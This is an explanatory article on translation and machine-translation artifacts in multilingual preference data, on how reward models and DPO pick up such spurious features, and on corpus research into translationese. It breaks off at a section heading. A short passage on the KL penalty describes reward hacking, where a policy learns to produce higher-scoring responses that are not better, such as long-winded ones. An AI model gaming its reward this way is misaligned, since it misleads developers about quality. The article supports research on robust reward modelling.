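# Artifacts in translated and model-generated preference data, and how reward models exploit them

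## Translated and model-written preference data, and how a reward model learns from it

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. Developers use this data late in a language model's training to turn a system that only continues text into one that answers questions usefully and declines harmful requests. Most preference data is in English. For other languages, developers usually machine-translate English data or have a language model write new data. Both methods leave consistent patterns in the text that may have nothing to do with how good a response is. A model trained on the comparisons can learn these patterns along with, or instead of, what its developers intended.

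Reward models are usually trained as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

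### A pair in Chinese

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a Chinese example in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. The prompt asks about the nutritional value of oil, and two answers both say that oil is a source of fat, that it supplies energy and essential fatty acids, and that people should eat it in moderation. One answer uses the everyday words 是 ("is") and 但 ("but"), and 能量 for "energy". The other, which they present as the product of back-translation (translation into another language and back), replaces these with the literary 乃 and 然, and with 热能 ("heat energy").

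The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, with the everyday version labeled "chosen" and the literary one "rejected". "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. Lambert points out that both may be correct, or both wrong.

A reward model is trained on many such pairs. It reads the prompt with one answer and returns a single number. A judge does a similar job in words. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model that receives a query, one or two responses and some criteria, and writes an explanation with a score or a verdict. The policy is the language model being trained, which will eventually answer the question about oil. If the reward model gives answers lower scores for using 乃 and 然, the policy will tend to drop them from its answers on every subject.

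### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rest on a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that A beats B is then the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the everyday answer about oil scores 2 and the literary one scores 1, the rule gives the everyday answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. Scores of 102 and 101 would again give 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. For the same reason, a trace that both answers carry equally tends to cancel out.

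Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. This loss has no term for why a response won. For example, if the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RRM*). Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model given only which response is longer would fit the data best by scoring the longer one higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

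### How scores change the policy

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before preference training. It trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token, so a model trained on translated examples learns their wording as well as their content.

In on-policy training the model learns from responses it has just generated itself, weighted by their scores. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained a Norwegian model this way. For each prompt the policy wrote eight responses, a judge graded them, and the training raised the probability of those above the group's average and lowered the rest. (Practitioners also use "on-policy" more loosely, for preference data that comes from the current family of models.)

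The KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Its name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the policy then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where the reference is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A larger β permits less movement.

The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score higher without being better. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a large policy can exploit the errors in that approximation. The best-known result is long-winded responses. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but it doesn't distinguish stylistic quirks from real improvements.

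Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry rule but replaces the score r(x, y) with β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more probable the response y is under the policy π than under the reference model π_ref. With β at 0.5, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has a score gap of 0.69, or a 67% chance of agreeing with the label. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, class DPO's reward model as implicit. This is inconvenient for anyone vetting a dataset, because any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses affects the policy directly, and there is no separate scoring model to examine first.

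### How developers make the data

Developers rely on translation and synthetic text largely because human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for it at around $500,000. High-quality preference data is also virtually absent in many languages, according to Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. Samuel and colleagues note that smaller languages often lack both native datasets and any instruction-following model fluent enough to write a substitute. Norwegian Bokmål, the language they study, has about five million speakers but no manually written instruction dataset.

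**Translating the prompt and both responses** is the simplest method, and it is still in use. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, assembled 86,000 English pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For its Hebrew model, *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) translated 150,000 examples with the developers' own base model, producing an even mix of English and Hebrew. Much of the preference data available for download is also translated. *CARE* (2025) lists Arabic and Chinese versions of two widely used English datasets, OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, as translations, and only HelpSteer3 as native.

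A translated preference pair keeps its English label. This is safe only if translation damages both responses about equally, since a mistranslated "chosen" response may no longer be the better one. The two responses may also come from different sources. In *MPO* (2025), a method for multilingual safety training, the model being trained writes the preferred response, a refusal, while the dispreferred response comes from an existing dataset. Google Translate then translates both.

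When **only the prompt is translated**, a model answers it directly in the target language and a reward model ranks the answers. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues translated 10,000 prompts, sampled four responses to each, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used 3,000 translated prompts with ten responses each, and tuned a parameter to keep chosen and rejected responses close in length. Both responses in a pair answer a translated question, but neither is itself a translation, and both contain patterns typical of the model that wrote them.

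**Translating one response and generating the other.** Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. Cohere's Command answered in English, and a translation system translated its answers into each language. Command R+ answered directly in each language. The translated response ranked worse in 91% of cases. Dang and colleagues wanted this contrast so that training would steer the policy away from translated-sounding text. But Command R+ was also the stronger multilingual model, so the 91% reflects both translation and a difference in ability. A reward model that could detect only translation would fit these labels by scoring the translated response about 2.3 lower than the other.

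**Model-written instructions and responses.** Pombal and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 scoring rubrics and had it write instructions in five non-English languages, then five responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5. They paired the response written for a score of 5 with each of the others, and the one written for a 4 with the one written for a 2. In each pair, the response written for the higher score is labeled as better, without anyone comparing the finished responses. They call this data "natively multilingual" because it is not translated, though a model wrote it rather than a fluent speaker.

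They also tested whether it matters how the data is produced, by training the same 7-billion-parameter model as a judge on either translated or Claude-written data in three non-English languages. On MM-Eval, a benchmark composed mostly of native speakers' data, the judge trained on Claude-written data was right 64.8% of the time, and the one trained on translated data 62.8%. On M-RewardBench, which is itself translated from English, the judge trained on translated data did better, with 78.2% against 76.9%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a translated benchmark may be a poor way to detect the harm that translated training data does.

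Zhang and colleagues deliberately made worse versions of reference answers by running them through a back-translation system. They kept the length within 5% of the original and labelled the results "rejected". They built these pairs to test judges. The reference answers are not all native text, since some are what they call high-quality translations. *CAPO* (2025) gets a similar contrast from existing records of translators' work, using the raw machine translation as the rejected response and the human-corrected version as the chosen one. This label has a firmer basis because a person judged that the raw output needed fixing.

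### Artifact, quality and spurious feature

An artifact is a regular trace of how a text was produced that has no bearing on the text's quality. Quality is what makes a response better for the person who asked, including accuracy, relevance and, for most readers, natural language. A spurious feature correlates with the preference label in a dataset but is not a reason for the preference. An artifact becomes a spurious feature when it appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse.

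Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, formally distinguish an answer's "causal" attributes, such as factuality, from spurious ones, such as length or formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so once those are known, length or formatting adds no information about it. They also assume that if someone repeated the whole process with other labellers and other response generators, the link between factuality and reward would be stable, while the links between spurious attributes and reward could change. The 91% that Dang and colleagues report looks unstable in this sense. If the stronger model had written the English answers and the weaker one had answered in the target language, the translated answers might well have won more often.

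Stiff, literal phrasing is harder to classify as an artifact. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model translated the English words "cats suffer night blindness" into Chinese with the verb 遭受. That verb is a literal match for "suffer", but Chinese speakers do not normally use it for falling ill, and the corrected version uses 患上, "to contract". The word meets the first half of the definition of an artifact because it is a trace of the English source. It fails the second half because it is also a mistake, and the expert translators who annotated such output for the paper marked overly literal phrases as errors.

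Existing definitions do not agree on such cases. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues define an artifact as anything that depends only on the two responses and not on the prompt. An awkward verb is awkward whatever the prompt, so under this definition fluency is an artifact, and a reward model should learn to ignore it. Samuel and colleagues treat fluency as a quality in its own right, separate from factual accuracy, and say that text should read as though a native speaker had written it. The *RRM* definition seems too broad for translated data, because a Chinese user has good reason to want the natural verb, 患上.

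A more workable test is to show a native reader both versions without saying how either was produced. If the reader objects to 遭受, a label against it is sound. The reader would not notice other traces, including many of the faint statistical tendencies that scholars have proposed as translation universals. A reward model that penalizes these unnoticed traces is responding to an artifact.

A reward model can penalize a real fault, such as stiff translated phrasing, too heavily. Suppose it has learned to deduct 2.3 points from any text that looks translated and to add 1.5 points for a correct answer over an incorrect one. It then wrongly scores a correct but stiff answer 0.8 points below a fluent but incorrect one, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives the correct answer a 31% chance of being preferred.

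More data of the same kind would not necessarily reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues show that when an artifact and quality are perfectly correlated, a reward model that rewards only quality and one that also rewards the artifact fit the labels equally well. Distinguishing the two models requires pairs in which the artifact and quality don't go together, such as an accurate answer in stiff Chinese paired with a fluent but inaccurate one.

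## What corpus studies show about translated language

A developer who suspects that a reward model penalizes translated text needs to know how such text differs from native text. Translation scholars have studied these differences since the 1980s, mostly in professional translations of novels, newspapers and parliamentary speeches, so incompetence explains little of what they found. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) describe translationese as a statistical phenomenon, in which ordinary features of a language, such as articles and connectives, occur at different rates in translations and in native text.

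### How researchers compare translated and native text

In the 1990s the translation scholar Mona Baker proposed studying translation with corpora, large collections of electronic text. According to Laviosa and Liu's *Translation Universals*, she favoured the comparable corpus, which pairs a collection of native text with a collection of translations into the same language from one or more others, matched for length, subject and period. If translated English newspapers repeat common words more often than native English newspapers of the same years, translation is a plausible cause. But the translators may have carried the repetition over from the original texts, and researchers can't check this with a comparable corpus because it doesn't include those texts.

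A parallel corpus aligns each source text with its translation, usually sentence by sentence, so a researcher can see what the translator added, dropped or changed. The researcher can't tell from this alone whether the translation is unusual in the target language, since native writers might phrase things the same way. Vilma Pápai's study of Hungarian therefore used both English texts aligned with their Hungarian translations and a separate collection of texts originally written in Hungarian.

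The third design uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into translated and native. Researchers typically cut the texts into chunks of about 2,000 words and describe each chunk by a set of counts. They train the classifier on nine tenths of the chunks, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every chunk has been tested. With equal numbers of translated and native chunks, guessing would be about 50% accurate, so accuracy above that level measures how well the counts can be used to tell the two apart.

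All three designs depend on knowing which language a text was first written in. This is hard to establish even for Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament and the field's most popular data source. Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn (2015), in *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese*, found that the tags for the speaker's language were often missing and sometimes contradicted each other, so they kept only sentence pairs whose tags agreed across five language versions of the proceedings.

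### The four proposed universals

Gideon Toury, an early translation theorist, wrote in 1980 of "universals of translational behaviour". Baker later defined universals as features typical of translated text that are "not the result of interference from specific linguistic systems", so they should appear whatever the source language. In 1996, Baker listed explicitation, simplification, normalisation and levelling out as universals.

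Explicitation means stating in the translation what the original leaves implicit, as when "It was raining. We stayed in" becomes "It was raining, so we stayed in." Blum-Kulka (1986), in *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, turned Toury's remarks about it into a hypothesis about cohesion, the visible links between sentences. The hypothesis is that a translation has more explicit links than its source, beyond any increase caused by differences between the two languages. The proposed cause is that translators must interpret a text before they can rewrite it, and they include some of that interpretation in the translation. Researchers usually measure explicitation by counting cohesive markers, such as "however", "besides" and "in other words".

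Linn Øverås tested the hypothesis on fiction translated between English and Norwegian. In both directions, translators made the text more explicit more often than they made it less explicit, although the English translations were less explicit than the Norwegian ones.

Translators also add facts. *PETra* (Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,000 sentence pairs, across twelve language pairs, in which the translator supplied background knowledge. For example, "5 degrees" became "5 degrees C" and "Tucson" became "Tucson (Arizona)". Such additions are rare, often under 1% of the words in a text. Many help the reader, so a preference for them would often be a preference for quality rather than for an artifact.

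Simplification is a tendency to make the language or message of a translation plainer. In 1983 Blum-Kulka and Eddie Levenston described its lexical side as "making do with less words". A translator might render "trudged", "strolled" and "marched" with the same everyday verb for walking. The most common measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, so the ratio is only comparable between samples of equal length. Another measure, lexical density, is the share of words that are content words, such as nouns and verbs, rather than grammatical words, such as "of" and "the".

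Sara Laviosa's 1996 doctoral thesis compared newspaper articles and narrative prose originally written in English with translations into English. The translations had lower lexical density, relied more on frequent words, and repeated those words more. Richard Xiao and colleagues later confirmed these patterns in translated Chinese.

Normalisation is the tendency of translations to conform to the typical patterns of the target language, in Baker's words "even to the point of exaggerating them". Toury proposed a similar "law of growing standardization", under which translators replace unusual features of the original with habitual options. For example, a German novelist's invented compound might become a stock English phrase. Dorothy Kenny measured normalisation by finding creative words and word combinations in German literary texts and checking how they were translated into English. Translators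 normalised less than half of each type, 44% of the creative words that occurred only once in the corpus and 16% of the creative combinations.

Levelling out concerns a whole group of texts. Baker suggested that translations "gravitate towards the centre of a continuum" and so resemble each other more than native texts do. If so, a native contract and a native gossip column, which differ greatly in formality, should differ less once translated. Researchers measure levelling out by how much a quantity such as lexical density varies from text to text, or by how much registers (kinds of text suited to different situations) differ from each other.

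### Interference

Interference is the transfer of the source language's words and structures into the translation. The classic example comes from Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. English often combines an adjective with a general noun, as in "a silly thing happened", while Swedish usually uses a pronoun instead. A literal translation gives *en fånig sak hände*, with the noun *sak* ("thing"), where a Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened") (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026, *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*). Both are understandable, but the noun construction appears more often in translations from English than in native Swedish.

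Other traces are closer to mistakes. English requires an article in "I am a translator", but Swedish normally omits it (*Jag är översättare*). Translation-influenced Swedish often keeps it (*Jag är en översättare*). Toury's "law of interference" covers both departures from the target language's normal practice, such as the extra article, and the overuse of acceptable constructions, as with *sak*. A Swedish reader has reason to object to the extra article, so only the overused construction is a plausible artifact in the sense set out earlier, and only if native readers don't mind it.

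Interference also makes some words rarer in translated text. The Finnish word *toisaalta* means roughly "on the other hand" but has no exact English equivalent. Anna Mauranen found that it was greatly under-represented in translated Finnish, whatever the source language or genre. Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit proposed a general explanation, the unique items hypothesis: translators under-use items that exist only in the target language because nothing in the source text prompts them. Tirkkonen-Condit confirmed it for Finnish verbs of sufficiency and for *-kin* and *-han*, two particles that attach to the ends of words.

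This is hard to reconcile with normalisation. If translators exaggerate whatever is typical of the target language, typically Finnish words should be more common in translated Finnish than in original Finnish, but they are less common. The two tendencies could affect different features, but a theory that predicts both needs to specify in advance which features will be overused and which underused.

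Toury also expected experienced translators to show less interference, and cultures to tolerate more of it when the source language is prestigious and the target language is "minor" or "weak". Most translated preference data goes in this direction, from English into languages with less text of their own.

### Which features give a translation away

The most useful ranking of these tendencies comes from Volansky's thesis, *On the Features of Translationese*, which became a journal article with Noam Ordan and Shuly Wintner in 2015. Volansky gave a classifier one type of feature at a time and measured how well it separated translated from native English in Europarl. The classifier was right about 72% of the time with the type-token ratio and 96% with function words, the grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "which". It reached 98% with part-of-speech trigrams, which are sequences of three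 word classes, such as article-adjective-noun.

The high accuracies have held up well. Rabinovich and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2017 with translations from many more European languages, into both English and French:

| Feature | Translated vs. native English | Translated vs. native French |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech trigrams | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Function words | 96.5% | 95.2% |
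| Cohesive markers | 86.5% | 85.3% |

The corpus that Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn built in 2015 extends the result to other genres. It adds Canadian parliamentary debates, literature, TED talks and political commentary to Europarl, with English, French and German as target languages. Function words alone distinguished translations from originals with at least 90% accuracy in every case. Some of these figures probably overstate how well function words identify translation. The native TED talks keep more marks of spoken language than the translations, which were composed in writing, and differences in topic may have made the political commentary easier to classify.

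The ranking suggests that a text's grammar is an excellent guide to whether it is a translation, and that its overall simplicity is a poor one. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the grammar classifiers had far more information to use. The type-token ratio is a single number, while the function-word lists run to more than 400 words and the 2015 and 2017 experiments used the 1,000 most frequent trigrams. The result therefore doesn't refute simplification, which could be a real difference in averages with a great deal of overlap between individual texts. Such overlap would make vocabulary range a less reliable test for translated responses.

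Classifiers that score near-perfectly on one kind of text become much less accurate when tested on another. Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn cite several experiments in which accuracy fell sharply after a change of genre, of source language, or from writing to speech. A classifier trained on translated parliamentary French, for example, can learn features specific to those texts rather than features of translation in general.

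Translated language is also easier to detect in longer texts. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, trained classifiers on 37 grammatical and textual features of English and German. Their F1 scores (close to accuracy when the classes are balanced) were between 74% and 84% on whole documents, which averaged a few hundred words, but only between 56% and 61% on single segments of one or a few sentences. A long chatbot answer is about the length of one of those documents, while a one-line answer contains very little evidence of whether it was translated.

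People are worse than classifiers at recognizing translated text. In *Lost in Translationese*, Wein and Schneider (2023) cite earlier experiments in which human raters could not reliably tell it from native text. Their own counts help to explain why. Adverbs made up 4.3% of the words in 1,000 translated English sentences from Europarl and 3.9% in 1,000 native ones. The translated sentences were also about 15% longer on average. Wein and Schneider attribute this to explicitation, but the two sets came from different speeches and so might have differed anyway. Few readers would notice either difference, but a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs could learn from both.

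### Recovering the source language

If interference is strong, it should be possible to tell which language a text was translated from. In 2011 Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan trained a classifier to identify whether English translations came from Italian, French, Spanish, German or Finnish, and it was right 92.7% of the time. They also found that a classifier trained to recognise translations from one language was less accurate on translations from another, and that accuracy fell further the more distant the two languages were.

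In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich and colleagues made the task harder by using 14 source languages and chunks of only 1,000 words. A classifier using part-of-speech trigrams identified the source language 75.6% of the time, compared with 7.1% for guessing. Most errors were between languages in the same family. When the options were just Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic, the classifier was right 90.6% of the time.

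They then tried to rebuild the languages' family tree from the English translations alone. For each source language, they counted the part-of-speech trigrams in 27,000 words of translated English. A clustering program repeatedly joined the languages or groups with the most similar counts until it had a single tree. They scored this tree's distance from an established one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the most distant possible), by comparing how far apart each pair of languages lay in the two trees.

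Trees from part-of-speech trigrams scored 0.35 on average and trees from function words 0.43, compared with 0.72 for random trees. The trigram tree grouped the languages into the three families and almost perfectly reproduced the branches within Germanic. Cohesive markers had identified translations with 86.5% accuracy, but they carry little information about the source language, and their trees scored 0.63, not far from random.

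The Parliament's translators used English as an intermediate language, so a Polish speech was translated into English and then from English into French. The classifier still identified the original language of the French translations 48.9% of the time, and trees built from the French text still placed the languages in roughly the right families. This result suggests that an intermediate language would weaken the traces of the original without removing them, even though developers often have no record of how a translated dataset was produced.

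Comparing the languages would predict some of the patterns behind these results. Verbs with particles, such as "turn down", are common in Germanic languages. English translations from Germanic languages overused them, and translations from Balto-Slavic languages underused them. Phrases like "the room of the guest" were most common in translations from Balto-Slavic languages, which also put "room" before "guest".

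Translators from Balto-Slavic languages used "the" significantly more than translators from the other families did, even though Balto-Slavic languages typically have no articles. Rabinovich and colleagues had anticipated this because Slavic speakers writing in German also overuse the definite article. A feature missing from the source language can be either underused or overused in the translation, so grammar alone is not enough to predict interference.

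### The dispute over universals

Critics argue that many supposed universals of translation are interference from the source language. Anthony Pym's example is the optional "that" in English sentences such as "he claimed that they left the room". Translators into English tend to keep it, which looks like explicitation. Pym pointed out that if the source language always requires its equivalent of "that", a translator who carries it over is following the source. Viktor Becher made the same argument about connectives. He called for researchers to abandon the idea that explicitation is inherent in translation and to study it only by comparing each translation with its original.

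Comparing translations in both directions can test this. If connectives increase only because Norwegian uses more of them than English, they should decrease when a text is translated from Norwegian into English. Øverås found an increase in both directions, which supports Blum-Kulka. But the increase was smaller in translations into English, so the languages or their translation norms seem to matter as well. *A multifactorial analysis of explicitation in translation* shows that the frequency of explicitation also varies with the relation between the clauses, even when the same connective expresses several relations.

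The family trees bear on this argument too. If translators took their connectives mainly from the source, one might expect translations from related languages to use similar numbers of them, and the trees built from cohesive markers to be more accurate than they were. Rabinovich and colleagues read the poor trees as evidence of a universal effect. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because related languages may link sentences differently. German and Swedish could differ in this while sharing much of their grammar. The trees also cover only European languages, and all the texts come from one parliament.

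The evidence for other universals is weaker. Simplification did not carry over well to simultaneous interpreting. In a study of English, Italian and Spanish speeches, Mariachiara Russo and colleagues found lower lexical density in only two language combinations, both with Spanish as the source. Pápai's Hungarian study supported the prediction that translations would be more explicit than native text, but not the prediction that scientific translations would be more explicit than literary ones.

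Of the proposed features of translated language, levelling out has the weakest support. Laviosa found more uniform lexical density in translated newspaper articles but not in translated narrative prose, and suggested that the tendency might not apply to fiction. Łukasz Grabowski later found levelling out in Polish literary texts, using word frequencies. Redelinghuys (2016), in *Levelling-out and register variation in the translations of experienced and inexperienced translators*, reviewed these results and tested whether translators blur the differences between registers. The translations still varied by register and showed little evidence of levelling out in either group.

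Researchers have measured the same proposed feature of translated language in different ways. Redelinghuys lists four measures for levelling out alone: lexical density, type-token ratio, readability scores and register variation. A negative result on one doesn't rule out a positive result on another. Pym adds that explicitation, simplification and normalisation overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. A translator who replaces a rare word with a common phrase may be doing all three.

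Classifier results show that translationese exists, at least in the languages and genres they cover. The dispute is about its causes, which affect whether findings from one language pair predict effects in another. A developer could study English-to-German data and apply the findings to Korean if the effects are universal, but would have to establish them again for each language pair if they are specific to particular pairs.

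### Translationese as a response to difficulty

Kunilovskaya proposes that the difficulty of translation could cause both universal and pair-specific effects. Staying close to the source or choosing a familiar phrase takes less effort than finding the most natural wording. Under pressure, translators put preserving the content first and accept less natural language. Literal phrasing, simplification and wordy explanation would then all be sensible ways to save effort. If this is right, harder passages should contain more translationese.

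To test this, Kunilovskaya used English and German speeches from the European Parliament, in both written translation and simultaneous interpreting. The classifier's estimated probability that a segment was a translation served as a "translatedness score". A separate statistical model then tried to predict this score from measures of difficulty. Some of these described the source sentence, such as the depth of its grammatical structure. Others described the step between the languages. One of the most informative was the entropy of a source word's translations:

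H(T | S) = −Σ P(t | S) log₂ P(t | S),

where P(t | S) is the share of cases in which translators rendered the source word S as t. A word that always receives the same translation has an entropy of 0. A word with four equally common translations has an entropy of 2 bits, and the translator has to choose among them.

Difficulty explained between 6% and 21% of the variation in the scores, with the highest figure for written translation from English into German. For German into English, the best models explained only 10%. Most of the variation is therefore unexplained, but the test may understate the effect of difficulty because the segment-level classifiers were only slightly better than chance. Much of the variation in their scores could be noise that no measure of difficulty would predict.

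In written translation, more complex source sentences went with more translationese, but in interpreting, source sentences that were more complex on two grammatical measures went with less. Kunilovskaya suggests that interpreters have no time to reproduce an elaborate sentence and so recast it in simpler, more natural forms. That is plausible, but it means that difficulty can increase or reduce translationese, depending on how the translator responds. A machine translation system has no comparable need to save effort, so we can't assume the explanation applies to machine-translated preference data.

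### Which tendencies are firm enough to predict from

Interference is the firmest basis for predicting what translated data will contain. It accounts for the grammatical patterns that identify both translated text and its source language, and it appears across genres and in the work of skilled professionals. Predictions must be specific to a language pair. In data translated from English, a developer can expect too many of the constructions that the target language permits but uses less than English does. In Swedish, these would include *sak* phrases and participles where a native writer would use a full clause. The developer can also expect too few of the common words that have no English counterpart. The case of "the" in translations from Balto-Slavic languages shows why each prediction needs checking against real text.

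It is also reasonable to predict that translated text will contain more connectives than native text. Cohesive markers distinguished translated from native text with more than 85% accuracy in both English and French, and Øverås found added cohesive links in translations from English to Norwegian and from Norwegian to English. The size of the excess is much less certain because it depends on the languages and on what the connective expresses.

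Translated responses are likely to have a narrower vocabulary on average, but the difference is too small to identify individual responses as translated. Normalisation is an even weaker basis for prediction, because the translators Kenny studied preserved most of the creative language they met and because it often predicts the opposite of interference. Levelling out has little support, and it is a property of a collection of texts, whereas a reward model scores one response at a time.

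The missing words are the easiest of these traces to overlook. No answer is wrong just because it lacks *toisaalta*, and a native speaker who reviewed the translated answers one by one might approve them all. The shortage appears only when someone counts the words across many answers and compares the result with a similar amount of native Finnish.

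## Predicting what machine translation does to a text

Machines produce most translated preference data, and their output only partly follows the tendencies of human translators. It exaggerates some of those tendencies, and the type of system determines which ones. Even so, a developer who knows the source language, the target language and the system can predict many of the artifacts in a translated dataset before reading it.

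Writing the predictions down first reduces the number of false alarms. *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News* (Kong and Macken, 2025) measured 236 features of Chinese texts. Even if translated and native texts did not differ, testing 236 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 12 apparent differences. A developer who tests only a handful of differences predicted in advance will get far fewer.

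One such prediction might be that Chinese answers translated from English by GPT-4o will use words for "but" more often than native writers do when answering similar questions. This specifies the source language, the target language, the system and the comparison text. The source language matters because each one leaves different traces in a translation. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) calls these traces "dialects", a term it takes from Koppel and Ordan. The system matters because the technology has changed twice. Statistical systems assembled translations from a table of phrases. Neural machine translation systems, which replaced them, learn from paired sentences and only translate. General-purpose language models translate when a user asks them to.

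### Why likely renderings exaggerate translationese

A neural system or language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually outputs one of the most likely. Suppose human translators render an English word with a common French word 70% of the time and with a rarer synonym 30% of the time. A system that has learned these proportions perfectly, but always outputs the more likely option, will use the common word every time. Real systems take context into account, so they use the synonym sometimes, but still less often than human translators do.

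Something similar may keep machine translations close to the source's word order. Translators who restructure a sentence do it in many different ways, so each version has a low probability, while those who stay close to the source tend to write nearly the same sentence, so that sentence is the most likely single output. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) cites earlier work showing that machine translations match the source word for word more often than human translations do. That work attributed part of the difference to beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and extends them.

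Systems could instead draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, which would bring back the rarer options but make translations less accurate. When Marmonier and colleagues ran a small neural system both ways, its average error score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 25, was 8.5 with beam search and 15.3 with random draws.

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, tested for this loss of variety and found that several kinds of system consistently produced less diverse text than they had learned from. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, measured the loss in more detail. They trained statistical and neural systems on about 1.5 million English-French and English-Spanish sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and had each system translate the sentences it had trained on. Unfamiliar material therefore can't explain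 the loss.

All nine measures showed less variety in the translations than in the original data. In the original French, 13.6% of the running words fell outside the 2,000 most frequent, compared with 11.8% in the output of a Transformer, the neural design that language models also use. Rarer word forms also became less common. The feminine *présidente* fell by 59%, from 1,490 occurrences in the original French to 617 in the Transformer's version, while the masculine singular *président* fell by less than 1%.

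The preference for common words is probably an artifact, but a system that avoids *présidente* will sometimes use the wrong form for a woman, which is an error.

### What remains after a human corrects the translation

In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's draft. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared raw machine translations, post-edited ones and human translations made from scratch, using news and subtitles in five translation directions. One direction appeared in two datasets, which gave six comparisons.

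In all six, the human translations had the most varied vocabulary, followed by the post-edited ones and then the raw output. For English-to-German subtitles, the type-token ratio was 10.9% lower in the raw output than in the human translations, and 3.9% lower in the post-edited text, so the post-editors had restored about two thirds of the missing variety. Toral attributes the remaining gap to priming by the draft, which leads post-editors to keep wording they would not have chosen themselves.

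To measure interference in grammar, Toral used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. He replaced every word with its word class and built one model of typical word-class sequences for the source language and another for the target language. Each translation T then received the score

PP(T, source-language model) − PP(T, target-language model).

A high score means that the sequences resemble the target language rather than the source language. Machine translations scored below human translations in all six comparisons. For the English-to-German subtitles, statistical systems scored 31% lower and neural systems only 6% lower, so the neural systems had removed most of the source-like order. But they did not use a more varied vocabulary than the statistical systems, since their type-token ratio was 12.2% below the human figure, compared with 9.6% below for the statistical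 systems.

That seems to conflict with Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the Transformer kept more variety than the other systems on most measures. The likely explanation is that Toral's subtitle translations date from 2015 and 2016, before the Transformer existed. The older type of neural network in the 2021 experiment also did worst on most measures of vocabulary.

Some of Toral's comparisons are weaker than others. In one news dataset, the human translators worked from Czech while the machines worked from English, German or Spanish. The subtitle translators were volunteers, whereas professionals did the post-editing. In the Chinese-to-English news, which avoids both problems, the type-token ratio was still 7.0% lower in raw machine output than in human translations, and 4.8% lower in post-edited text.

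Datasets such as *CAPO* use post-edited text as the chosen response. Toral's results imply that this text still contains traces of the machine's draft. A reward model trained to compare it with the raw output learns to score text with fewer traces higher, but none of the text in those comparisons is free of them.

Readers don't clearly object to the traces of machine translation that remain after post-editing. Toral cites a survey in which 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada preferred post-edited translations of library information, 42% preferred human translations and 9% preferred the raw machine output. But in an earlier study with a software manual, 63% of readers chose the human translation and 37% chose the post-edited one.

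Machine translation leaves different traces from human translation, not just stronger ones. *How Human is Machine Translationese?* (Bizzoni, Juzek and colleagues, 2020) compared human and machine translations of writing and speech. The machine translations showed some translationese but did not reproduce the human patterns. A classifier trained on human translations might therefore miss machine translations, and developers should check predictions from the corpus literature against the output of the translation system they used.

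### Unnatural phrasing in language-model translations

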